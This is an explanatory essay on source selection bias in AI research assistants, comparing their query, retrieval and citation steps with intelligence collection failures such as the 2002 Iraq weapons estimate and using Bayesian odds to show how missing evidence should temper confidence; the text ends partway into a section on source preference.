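# Source selection bias in AI research assistants: lessons from intelligence analysis

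## How analysts and AI research assistants turn sources into judgements

An AI research assistant is a language model that searches for documents, selects some of them and writes a cited summary to answer a question. It writes for a decision maker, the person who acts on the summary and usually does not read the documents behind it. Source selection bias is error caused by using documents that differ systematically from the relevant evidence as a whole. Human analysts at intelligence agencies do the same job for decision makers, and the agencies have worked on the same error for decades.

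In an invented case, a hospital's purchasing manager asks an AI research assistant whether a new wound dressing prevents infections. The assistant finds four trials, all reporting fewer infections among patients who wore the dressing. It summarizes them correctly, provides working links, and concludes that the dressing is effective. But it missed the other six trials, which found no benefit. Two were published only in Portuguese, three are in a registry that the search engine does not index, and one is on a journal site that blocks automated readers. Together, the ten trials suggest that the dressing does not prevent infections, but checking the assistant's answer against its citations would not reveal the error.

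### From question to report

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, defines intelligence analysis as finding things out about the world in order to decide what to do next. Agencies usually draw this work as a cycle. The number and names of the steps vary, but most versions include a question, collection, evaluation, analysis and a report.

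The question comes from a client, such as a minister or the head of an investigation. The *Criminal Intelligence Manual for Analysts* (2011), a training text from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, makes client and analyst jointly responsible for making the question clear. Collection means gathering data to answer it, from public sources, from restricted databases or by covert means. The manual tells analysts to choose sources for their relevance, not because they are easy to reach. Evaluation means judging how reliable the source of each item is and how good the information is. (American agencies also use the word for the review of their own finished work.) In analysis, the analyst combines the items and draws inferences from them, and the client then receives the result in a report. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* calls what collectors bring in "raw" intelligence and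 what policymakers receive "finished" intelligence.

Real work is less orderly than the diagram. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) points out that analysts drive collection as well as receive its results. An analyst who notices a gap can ask for more information, which starts the cycle again.

AI research assistants now follow a similar loop. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey that lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the commercial systems, describes the common design as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. The process is easier to compare with intelligence work when divided into query, retrieval, selection, synthesis and citation.

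At the query stage, the model turns the question into searches. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this, including writing all the sub-questions at once, which is fast but leaves no room to correct course, and writing each one based on what the last one found. For the retrieval stage that follows, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces an assistant's tools to search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, and a fetch opens one page. The model alternates between searching and fetching until it stops, and the material it has gathered forms an evidence pool. The paper treats the report as a function of the question and that pool. A document outside the pool therefore cannot affect the answer unless the model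 remembers its contents from training.

Selection determines which sources the system reads closely. A filter typically scores the candidates for relevance and keeps the top few, sometimes in compressed form. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research system that retrieves roughly 100 candidates and picks 25 to 30 to read in full. Synthesis turns the selected material into prose, and citation attaches sources to its sentences. A citation does not show how much of the source the model read. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that models with search often answer from snippets alone, so MuninAI records whether the system saw the full text, the abstract or only a snippet of each cited source.

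| Intelligence work | AI research assistant | How relevant evidence can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Question: the client states what he or she needs to know | Query: the model rewrites the question as searches | The searches cover part of the question, or use only one side's vocabulary |
| Collection: officers and analysts obtain reports | Retrieval: a search engine returns a ranked list | Documents outside the index or far down the list never arrive |
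| Evaluation: an analyst rates each source and each item | Selection: a filter or the model keeps some results | A low score removes the document altogether |
| Analysis: the analyst draws inferences from the whole | Synthesis: the model combines what it kept | Findings that fit badly shrink to a clause or vanish |
| Report: the client receives finished intelligence | Citation: the answer lists its sources | The reader sees what the model cited and not what it dropped |

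The parallel is weakest in the third row. Analysts rate a report and can pass it on with its rating, whereas assistants score sources and discard those below a cutoff. UNODC warns against this, advising analysts to assess as much information as possible when they combine it, because someone who excludes items at the start can easily miss the one that matters. Assistants filter early because irrelevant pages mislead language models and reading takes time and money. Shi and colleagues accept this trade-off but note that heavy filtering can remove correct information along with the noise.

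Assistants are also less dependable than analysts at returning to collection when they find a gap. Good models do search again, but the model also decides when to stop. Yu and colleagues found that stopping too early was among the most common failures of GPT-5-mini, one of the models they tested.

### What counts as source selection bias

Source selection bias, as defined at the start, is a property of the whole set of documents. Each of the four trials in the dressing case is a good source, and the bias becomes visible only when they are compared with the other six. The bias is also systematic. An assistant that read 30 trials drawn at random from 100 would know less than one that read them all, but its errors would not lean in any particular direction. Bias arises when the reason a document is left out is connected with what it reports. For instance, favorable trials might be more likely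 to reach large English-language journals, while disappointing ones stay in a registry. When this happens while someone is still gathering evidence, before anyone weighs it, the narrower term is collection bias.

Several other faults produce misleading answers, and they need different checks. An invented citation points to a document that does not exist, so a reader can expose it by looking for the document. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) quotes citation hallucination rates of 11 to 57 percent across commercial models. In a factual error, the document exists but the answer misreports it, so the reader has to open the document and compare it with the answer. The same paper reports that more than 94 percent of the links from the strongest models worked, but the linked pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims, depending on the model.

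Neither check can detect a missing document. Two doctored passages in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests whether language models can grade research agents, show the difference between fabrication and omission. One changes "selenate" to "selenite" in a sentence about fertilizing crops, a fabrication that comparing it with the source exposes. Another keeps the general claim that a UN water target is connected with other development goals, but drops the specific connections and the report that supported them. Comparing that passage with the source turns up no false statement, because what remains is true.

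AI models can also leave out many points even when they rarely invent any. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models wrote long answers about papers on microbes and cancer. Each left out between 64 and 68 points that experts had included, and made between zero and seven false or distorted statements. These omissions were from within papers, so they are not strictly source selection bias, but they suggest that a low rate of invention is poor evidence of completeness.

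Bias in weighing evidence is hard to tell apart from bias in selecting it, because both produce wrong answers with real citations. Researchers can separate the two by giving the model a fixed set of documents. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports a test of this kind on GPT-5.4, with a false summary planted among the sources. The model got 12 of 100 tasks right when it had to search for the underlying records, and 91 when it was given all the records along with the same false summary. This suggests that it could usually weigh the evidence correctly once it had all of it. The separation is imperfect, because in some of the failed searches the model had retrieved the decisive record and still gave the wrong answer.

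*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring source selection on a large scale. It scored 761,495 citations on whether the source suited the subject, whether the source's purpose suited the question, and whether the answer reported the source faithfully. Failures on the three scores were close to independent, since 0.42 percent of citations failed on all three, which is what chance would produce from the separate failure rates. A model that reports its sources faithfully may therefore still choose them badly. But this method judges citations one at a time, so the four dressing trials would pass.

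### Bayes' rule in odds form

Some questions have an answer that one more document would settle. Dstl calls these puzzles and contrasts them with mysteries, where the analyst can only judge what the available signs make more or less likely. For mysteries it helps to have an exact account of how much a piece of evidence should move a judgement, and Bayes' rule provides one. Its odds form is short:

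odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b), so odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75 percent.

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick explained the rule to fellow analysts with the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. The analyst only has to judge how well each hypothesis predicts the move, not how likely war is. Evidence with a ratio far from 1 is diagnostic, meaning it separates the hypotheses. But if a large power has spent weeks threatening its neighbor, it may move troops whether it intends to invade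 or only to frighten. The ratio then falls to about 1, and the move is no longer diagnostic. Analysis of competing hypotheses, which scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis, relies on the same comparison.

In the dressing case, suppose that a trial has an 80 percent chance of a favorable result if the dressing works and a 20 percent chance if it is useless. A favorable result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and an unfavorable one has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The manager begins with even odds, 1 to 1.

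- With the four favorable trials, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6 percent that the dressing works.
- With all ten trials, the odds become 256 × (1/4)⁶ = 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 percent.

The arithmetic is right both times. (Multiplying in this way assumes that the trials are independent, given the truth about the dressing. Four articles about a single trial would not earn a factor of 256.)

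A manager who has seen only four trials can still reach a better estimate than 256 to 1 by asking how those four were selected. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" selling a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements but can leave facts out. The buyer therefore learns that this arguer chose to mention a certain fact, and must calculate the likelihood ratio for that choice.

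Suppose the manager knows that ten trials took place. If the assistant had picked four of them at random and all were favorable, the ratio would be 256. Now suppose instead that the manufacturer supplied the trials, and that it would show four favorable ones whenever at least four existed. Ten trials of a working dressing will include at least four favorable results 99.9 percent of the time, but ten trials of a useless one will do so about 12 percent of the time, so the ratio drops to roughly 8. If the manufacturer hands over every favorable trial and withholds the rest, the other six must have been unfavorable, and the ratio is 1/16. The same four accurate documents can therefore be strong evidence for the dressing, modest evidence for it or good evidence against it, depending on the rule that selected them.

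### Accident and design

Source selection often goes wrong without anyone intending it. Some pages are inaccessible to AI assistants, and these are not a random sample. When Seo and colleagues tried to download the 396,670 distinct pages that their ten models had cited, they obtained 58.3 percent, and the failures clustered on forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors. UNODC cautions that leaving out material purely because of its language can seriously damage an analysis, and a model that searches in English will leave out a good deal without anyone deciding that it should. Ranking also affects selection. If a model sees only the top results, its choice of sources depends on the search engine's ranking criteria, and Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely too heavily on sources they find early. People also favour early results. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please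 You* (2023), an article on software that picks reports for intelligence analysts, notes that users click items near the top even when later ones are just as relevant. If the software treats those clicks as a sign of quality, an arbitrary early ranking can reinforce itself.

An adversary can also bias the selection. Someone who wants the manager to buy the dressing may only need to publish the four favorable trials in English, on pages that load easily and rank well, and leave the rest in the registry, without forging anything. Intelligence services consider this a form of deception. Because models often answer from snippets, an adversary also has reason to shape the few lines that appear in search results.

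The four citations look the same whether accident or an adversary produced them. If the gap is accidental, it usually helps to search in another language, try another index, or send a request to the registry. But an adversary who knows how the assistant searches can prepare for this wider search too, and may have placed documents there that are true but favor the adversary.

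## Collection bias and the evidence nobody gathered

An intelligence agency collects what its satellites can photograph, what its agents can get close to and what its linguists can read. Its analysts judge from that material, so collection bias can set in before any of them makes a mistake. A well-documented example is the badly wrong 2002 American assessment of Iraq's weapons. Several groups of investigators later reviewed the reports behind it.

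### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint view of the American intelligence agencies on a question. Five months before the invasion of Iraq, the agencies judged in one such estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year, and most of them believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence of biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear program after 1991.

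The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) gives three main causes for the intelligence failure on Iraq's weapons: the agencies could not collect good information, they made serious errors in analyzing what they had, and they did not make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. The shortage of information made the other failings worse, because the analysis had to rely mostly on a few weak items.

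Most of the agencies' intelligence collection in Iraq covered something other than the weapons programs. Until 1998 they relied on UN inspectors, who were there to verify that Iraq had disarmed. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) criticized the agencies for not developing enough sources of their own to replace the inspectors when they left. According to *Case Study*, the WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, the CIA then had no dedicated sources of its own in the country reporting on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The CIA rewarded its recruiting officers largely for the number of agents they recruited, which favored people who were easy to recruit but often several steps removed from useful information. Technical barriers kept the National Security Agency from intercepting the conversations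 most likely to help. Until 2000, imaging satellites mainly served military operations such as the patrols over Iraq's no-fly zones. Some of the information the agencies did receive was fabricated, most notoriously by an informant code-named Curveball.

The agencies' questions narrowed the evidence further. Senate staff reviewed the directives used to tell collectors of human intelligence what to ask their sources. All of these were based on the presumption that Iraq had active weapons programs, and none included an instruction to find out whether it did. The WMD Commission found that collectors also belittled or failed to pursue people who might have offered another view. Several sources did say before the war that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but officers took such reports for disinformation. One of these sources added that Iraq would never admit this because the admission would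 be suicidal in the Middle East. That was close to the truth, since Saddam Hussein was bluffing, especially toward Iran.

Collecting more intelligence in the same ways mostly just increased the number of reports. After the CIA set up a task force on Iraqi weapons in 2001, its new sources yielded over 400 reports, compared with 90 in 2000. Sensors that pick up physical traces, such as chemicals or radiation, produced more than 1,000 reports on the subject between June 2000 and January 2003, but the WMD Commission noted that none of these was a definitive sign of weapons activity.

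Some of the extra collection was misleading. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002, and came to include ammunition depots that nobody had photographed regularly before. The Commission found that analysts did not know how much coverage had grown and mistook the additional sightings for additional activity. Suppose trucks visit a depot on one day in five. Ten photographs a month will show trucks about twice and 25 will show them about five times, although nothing at the depot has changed. Imagery of this kind was the main basis for the judgement that Iraq had recently added to its chemical stockpile. Imagery analysts concluded after the war that the activity was probably ordinary maintenance and supply. The Senate Intelligence Committee heard conflicting accounts of how well analysts understood the change. One account described constant feedback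 that let analysts distinguish more coverage from more activity, but some analysts had not noticed any significant increase in collection.

Better collection might still not have produced the right answer. The head of the postwar search thought only six or seven senior officials had known of Saddam's decision to halt the programs, and Saddam's own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002. But the agencies could have been much less confident, as the State Department's intelligence bureau was about the nuclear program. In its dissent, the bureau thought the detected activities did not make a compelling case, and it declined to predict when Iraq might get a bomb.

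### Why missing evidence has so little effect

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA officer Richards Heuer argues that analysts should notice what evidence is missing, estimate how it might affect their conclusions, and adjust their confidence to match. He thinks "out of sight, out of mind" better describes what people do.

He relies on an experiment that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1977. They showed experienced mechanics a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. It had seven main branches: the battery charge, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. A second group saw the tree with three of the branches removed. If they had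 fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved all the cars from those branches to "all other problems", but they moved only half. As an invented example, if the three branches had accounted for 40 cars, the second group would have added 20 to "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the remaining branches. People who were not mechanics did much worse.

The experiment concerned cars, and Heuer inferred that it applies to intelligence. He argues that analysts probably find it harder to allow for gaps than the mechanics did, because the mechanics had an orderly diagram of a subject they knew well. Even with the catch-all branch in front of them the whole time, the mechanics corrected only half of the error. A line at the end of an AI research assistant's answer saying that other sources may exist is therefore a weak safeguard.

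Heuer gives another reason for overconfidence. When a small body of evidence is consistent, people trust it more than its size justifies. He suggests asking how likely further reports, if available, would be to agree with the ones in hand. The purchasing manager with four favorable trials of a wound dressing would benefit from asking this.

### The arithmetic of silence

Bayes' rule gives the weight an analyst should attach to hearing nothing. Let c, the coverage, be the probability that an agency's sources would report a weapons program if it existed. Assume for now that they never report a program that does not exist. The probability of silence is then 1 − c if there is a program and 1 if there is none, so the likelihood ratio is 1 − c.

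| Coverage (c) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of a program after silence, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 47% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 29% |

Finding no evidence of a program should hardly change an analyst's mind when coverage is 0.1, but at 0.9 it should convince an analyst who thought the program likely that it is unlikely.

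American intelligence agencies misread a lack of evidence about Iraq twice, in opposite directions. In November 1990 they had not detected a coordinated nuclear weapons program, and judged that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that they had overestimated their coverage, and that the program was far larger than any intelligence service had thought. By 2002 they had overcorrected, and the WMD Commission found that analysts had begun to view the absence of evidence as evidence of Iraq's ability to deceive them. One of the high-confidence judgments in the agencies' estimate, as reprinted in *Key Judgments* (King, 2003), was "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs."

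Successful concealment lowers coverage, but coverage cannot fall below zero, so the likelihood ratio for silence, 1 − c, cannot rise above 1. Even under perfect concealment, silence is no evidence either way about whether a program exists. Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors was a reason to suspect hidden weapons, but analysts had observed that obstruction, so it was separate evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

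There are exceptions. If sources sometimes report programs that do not exist, with probability f, the ratio becomes (1 − c)/(1 − f). It exceeds 1 only if a report is more likely when there is no program than when there is one. Silence can also be evidence of activity, as when an army stops using its radios before an attack. Heuer advises analysts to ask whether a lack of information is normal or a sign of something unusual.

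When several sources are silent, their ratios multiply only if the sources would fail for unrelated reasons. Ten independent sources with a coverage of 0.1 each give a combined ratio of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If one security service blocks all ten at once, the ratio stays at 0.9. An analyst who is unsure of a source's coverage can average over the possibilities. If the coverage is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the ratio is 0.5.

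Someone still has to supply a figure for c. The staff of the Joint Chiefs tried something similar in September 2002, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked what percentage of Iraq's weapons programs was unknown. In a reply quoted by the International Business Times, they estimated American knowledge of various aspects of the programs at between 0 and about 75 percent. According to the National Security Archive's *It is big* (2016), they thought American knowledge of how and where Iraq made biological weapons might be up to 90 percent incomplete. In their briefing, excerpted in the Rumsfeld Papers' *Newly-Declassified Document Released* (2011), they admitted that "we don't know with any precision how much we don't know".

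These percentages describe how much of a program the agencies knew about, which presupposes that there was one, so they are not quite coverage in the sense used here. Still, they would have given a reader reason not to put much trust in a confident list of Iraqi weapons. The National Security Archive reports that nobody showed the document to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the case against Iraq to the UN, but Rumsfeld insisted that it was all shared.

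### Remedies and their record

A collection plan starts from the question, not from the sources at hand. If the question is whether a country has a chemical weapons program, the planner writes down the possible answers, including that there is no program, and asks what traces each would leave. A working program needs raw materials, plants, trained staff and guarded storage. An abandoned one leaves destroyed stock, scientists in new jobs and officials who remember the order to stop. For each trace, the planner identifies a source that could reveal it, asks a collector to approach that source, sets a deadline and checks what came back.

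The agencies tried part of this in 2000, when a new center brought collectors and analysts together to find gaps in the collection on Iraqi weapons. The center recommended pointing satellites at suspected weapons sites, which led to much of the growth in imagery. It also recommended that the National Security Agency examine one source of signals, but the agency did not pursue this vigorously. The effort increased collection, but its aim was to get a better view of the programs, and the directives to collectors still did not include finding out whether the programs existed.

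The next step is to list the collection gaps, though the Iraq case shows that even a thorough list can change nothing. *Collection and Analysis on Iraq* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by four former senior intelligence officers, describes a comprehensive brief that the CIA director's weapons center published at about the same time as the estimate, detailing what analysts still needed to know about Iraq's weapons. Nobody turned the gaps into requests for information, and the gaps raised no doubts about the prevailing view. The review also found that many reports properly warned about missing evidence, but that the growing need for such warnings did not lead anyone to reexamine the assumptions.

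Heuer's remedy is for the analyst to name the missing variable, consider the values it might take, and adjust the judgement, especially the confidence in it, accordingly. For the wound dressing, the missing variable is the number of unfavorable trials the assistant did not see. The four favorable trials gave odds of 256 to 1 that the dressing works. Two unseen unfavorable trials would cut the odds to 16 to 1, and four would bring them back to even. The manager can then ask whether four missing trials are plausible, which is easier to answer than whether the evidence is complete.

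Analysts can also decide in advance which signs would change their minds. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay by Davis, a longtime CIA analyst, about the period before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. The supervisor of the analysts responsible told Davis that they had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it came, they decided to wait for another, and then for a third, by which time the war had begun. A written list of indicators would have made it harder to keep waiting for one more sign. But such a list can also fail. The analysts assumed that Egypt would not fight until it had rebuilt its air force, while its president planned to counter Israeli aircraft with ground-launched missiles. If they had made a rebuilt air force their indicator, its absence would have reassured them until the attack.

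The last remedy is to request evidence that would refute the leading view. CIA analysts said after the war that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Such a source is extremely hard to find, but easier tests were available. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as the ones in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Someone asked to find the best harmless explanation for the tubes would have looked at those rockets first.

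Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from case histories. Heuer cites an experiment showing that people neglect missing evidence, but offers his remedy only as advice. The agencies tried a collection plan and a list of gaps on Iraq, and neither corrected the estimate. Because nobody questioned whether the weapons existed, this failure is stronger evidence against the form of planning they used than against planning in general. The case for fixing indicators in advance rests on an anecdote told ten years after the event. The inquiries into Iraq show only what happened without requests for refuting evidence.

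### What an assistant could run

An AI research assistant could combine these remedies in a procedure of five steps:

1. Before searching, write down what documents should exist if the answer is yes and what should exist if it is no, and where each kind would be.
2. Estimate the coverage of the search tools for each kind of document.
3. Search for both answers, and record the indexes, the languages and the pages that would not open.
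4. Where a search finds nothing, use the likelihood ratio 1 − c, and draw no conclusion from silence if the coverage is unknown.
5. Print the gaps next to the conclusion, with the effect that each could have on it.

For the second step, the assistant can search for documents already known to exist. Suppose the hospital has a complete list of trials of an older dressing, ten in journals and ten only in a registry. The assistant searches without seeing the list and finds nine of the journal trials and one of the registry trials. Its coverage is about 0.9 for journals and 0.1 for the registry. If it then finds no unfavorable trial of the new dressing, that is good evidence that the journals contain none, but almost no evidence about the registry. A single average of 0.5 would hide this difference. Ten test documents also give only a rough estimate, since a tool that finds one in ten could easily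 have a true coverage anywhere from almost 0 to 0.4.

Testing the tools in this way takes time and money, but finding the records was GPT-5.4's main weakness in the DRNOISE experiment.

For the new dressing, the printed gap might read:

> The search found four trials, and all of them favor the dressing. It could not reach the trial registry, and one journal site blocked access. Four unfavorable trials there would cancel out this evidence.

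The obvious objection is that an assistant cannot list sources it doesn't know exist. An unknown registry would be missing from both its plan and its printed gaps, and a tidy list of other gaps may make the answer look more complete than it is. The history of the Iraq estimate partly supports this objection. In twelve years the agencies did not produce a single analysis of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. But that possibility was not hard to state, and software can be made to search for the negation of every claim that something exists. Working out that Saddam might disarm and then hide the fact to deter Iran took more imagination, and no checklist would guarantee it.

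An assistant can sometimes estimate how many documents it has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. An assistant can do the same with two searches. If one search finds 20 documents and a separate search finds 15, with 10 in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. The two searches found 25 different documents between them, so about five are probably still missing.

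This works only if the searches don't miss the same sources. Two searches for trials of the new dressing through the same engine would return the same four, for an estimated total of 4 × 4/4 = 4. The assistant would conclude that it had found every trial, when there were six more. For the second search, the assistant needs to use another index or language, or ask someone who knows the field. If none of these is available, it should report that as a gap too.

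## How AI research assistants choose their sources

An AI research assistant can lose evidence at every step from query to citation. This matters because models readily adopt the positions of the sources they read. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine leading models human-written arguments on contested issues, and every model changed its stance on many of the issues.

### Queries, indexes and rankings

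Assistants rarely search for a question as the user typed it. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected answers to commercial questions for 90 days, from June to September 2026, then sent the questions again through interfaces that show the searches behind each answer. GPT-5.4 nano, the small OpenAI model they used, turned each question about home internet into roughly four keyword queries and kept only 43 percent of the question's words. It added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28 percent of its queries. It included a brand in its searches 67 percent of the time if it would have recommended that brand without searching, compared with 11 percent otherwise. The model's searches therefore partly favor brands it would already recommend, which puts little-known competitors at a disadvantage.

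The queries also change from one run to the next. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared 2.7 percent of their queries and 15 percent of their cited pages, so the sources in a single answer are only one of many different lists the assistant could have produced.

GPT-5.4 nano cited only pages that its search tool had returned, and a user cannot easily check the tool's coverage with a public search engine. For the same queries, 97 percent of the pages the tool retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results, and 99 percent were missing from Bing's top 30. A public engine is therefore a better choice for a second search than the assistant's own tool, although about half of the retrieved pages came from websites that appeared in Google's top 50.

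The tool returned 26 pages per question on average, and the model cited three. It cited 44 percent of the pages ranked first but only 3.5 percent of those ranked 11th to 20th. Pages near the top may be better, so in a separate test Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources and rotated their order. GPT-5.4 nano cited a source in 60 percent of answers when that source came first and 43 percent when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited a source 57 to 59 percent of the time in every position, so a model can do this task without favoring the first source.

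### Writing to be cited

Publishers now write pages with AI assistants in mind, a practice called generative engine optimization. Its advocates often promise gains of up to 40 percent. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, traces that figure to an experiment in which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote an answer from five pages it was given. Adding quotations to one page raised its share of the answer, with earlier text counting more, from 19.3 to 27.2 percent. The experiment did not test whether a search would have found the page. Martinez also describes a later test that included a real search of 171,003 documents. In that test, rewriting the body of a page for AI readers made it about 6 percent less likely to be cited, because the search found it less often.

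Chen and Koudas used live systems to test the usual advice on getting pages cited. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18 percent more citations than pages without one. But such blocks are more common on websites that assistants cite often anyway. Among pages of the same website, those with a block received 3 percent fewer citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Summary boxes, author details and machine-readable labels also lost their apparent benefit in this comparison.

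How closely a page matched the users' questions still predicted its citations when compared with other pages of the same website. A page whose title was one standard deviation closer to the questions received 14 percent more citations, and a closely matching paragraph was associated with a similar increase. But all the page features together explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in GPT-5.4 nano's citations between pages of the same website, while how often and how high its search tool returned a page explained 32 percent. These are associations, since nobody rewrote the pages to test whether their citations would change.

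In the hospital example, a manufacturer's page titled "Does this dressing prevent infections?" would match the purchasing manager's question much better than a registry entry with a protocol number for a title. The manufacturer has a commercial reason to write for the question, and the people who maintain the registry do not. (Flooding the web with many such pages is a form of deception and needs other defenses.)

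### Language, paywalls and dates

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots from February 9 to 22, 2026, on multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini. They averaged 79 percent on the Hindi questions and 89 to 91 percent on those in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Across all languages, more than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the chatbots failed to find the right source or the relevant content.

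The Hindi stories differed from the others, so language may not explain the whole gap. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, avoided this problem by keeping the questions in English and translating the supporting documents so that they were spread across 12 languages. With the best search tool tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 65 to 49 percent, and the share of the evidence that its searches found fell from 73 to 60 percent. Three other models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) were given all the supporting documents and still lost 4 to 9 points when the documents were in mixed languages. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore occurs during the search, but some occurs when the model reads the documents.

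One cause of source selection bias is the reranker, a model that reorders search results before the assistant reads them. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that current rerankers favor documents in English and in the language of the query. But a high share of English sources does not prove bias. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) points out that for most questions in a common test set, only the English Wikipedia contains the answer, so a search has good reason to favor English there. Matching the user's language does not guarantee a suitable source either. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health answers, notes that questions in Spanish may bring up translated pages from American institutions, which may not suit a reader in a Spanish-speaking country.

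Paywalls are harder to study because a list of citations does not show which articles the assistant could not open. Suzgun and colleagues note that chatbots had an advantage in their test if their developers had more permissive crawling agreements with the BBC. The same would apply to any publisher that allows some companies' software and blocks others. Searching for articles already known to exist, as suggested earlier for trial registries, would expose such a gap.

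Dates also affect selection. GPT-5.4 nano added the current year to 23 percent of its queries, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to only 2 percent. Chen and Koudas found slightly fewer citations for older pages, but the effect did not hold in all their checks. Martinez describes a controlled experiment in which recent dates influenced citation, and cautions that a recent date helps with a question about current events but not necessarily with a stable definition. If a dressing has not changed, a ten-year-old trial of it is as informative as a new one, but a search that includes "2026" may miss the older trial.

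### What the model opens next

The first documents an assistant reads influence what it looks for next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this on 200 questions from medical reviews. They scored each available study from −1, for a decrease in the outcome of interest, to 1, for an increase. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, then searched these studies for four rounds. Xiao and colleagues changed only the order of the results, putting either the supporting or the opposing studies first. This moved the mean score of the studies the models opened by an average of 0.24.

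The effect was larger in a test of the public agent Open Deep Research on 36 other tasks. The mean score of the agent's first two documents moved by 0.58. Each pair of runs began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 64 percent of the pairs.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction. Their software predicts what every available document will show and records how likely the agent was to choose each one. When the agent opens a document it was unlikely to choose, the software gives more weight to any error in its prediction for that document, much as pollsters give extra weight to people who rarely answer surveys. This reduced the gap between the estimate and the average of all the available documents by 9 percent on the medical questions and 60 percent for the public agent.

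The method needs a list of the available documents, so it cannot correct for a trial that nobody knows about. If the assistant has no chance of opening some listed documents, the method gives a range for the average. Suppose the purchasing manager knows that ten trials exist but the assistant can reach only four, all favorable. If a favorable trial scores 1 and an unfavorable one scores −1, the average of all ten must lie between (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2 and (4 + 6)/10 = 1. The true average in the example is −0.2, the bottom of the range. The range is too wide to show whether the trials are favorable overall, but a manager who saw it would not treat the four trials as the whole record.

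### Preferring a source for its name

Even when two documents are equally useful and equally easy to find, a model may favor one because of who published it. The most thorough test of this source preference is *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026), which covers 12 models: GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Acting as agents, the models handled 4,822 requests for products, places to stay or scholarly works. They wrote their own searches, saw up to ten results at a time, and selected the ones that fit the request.

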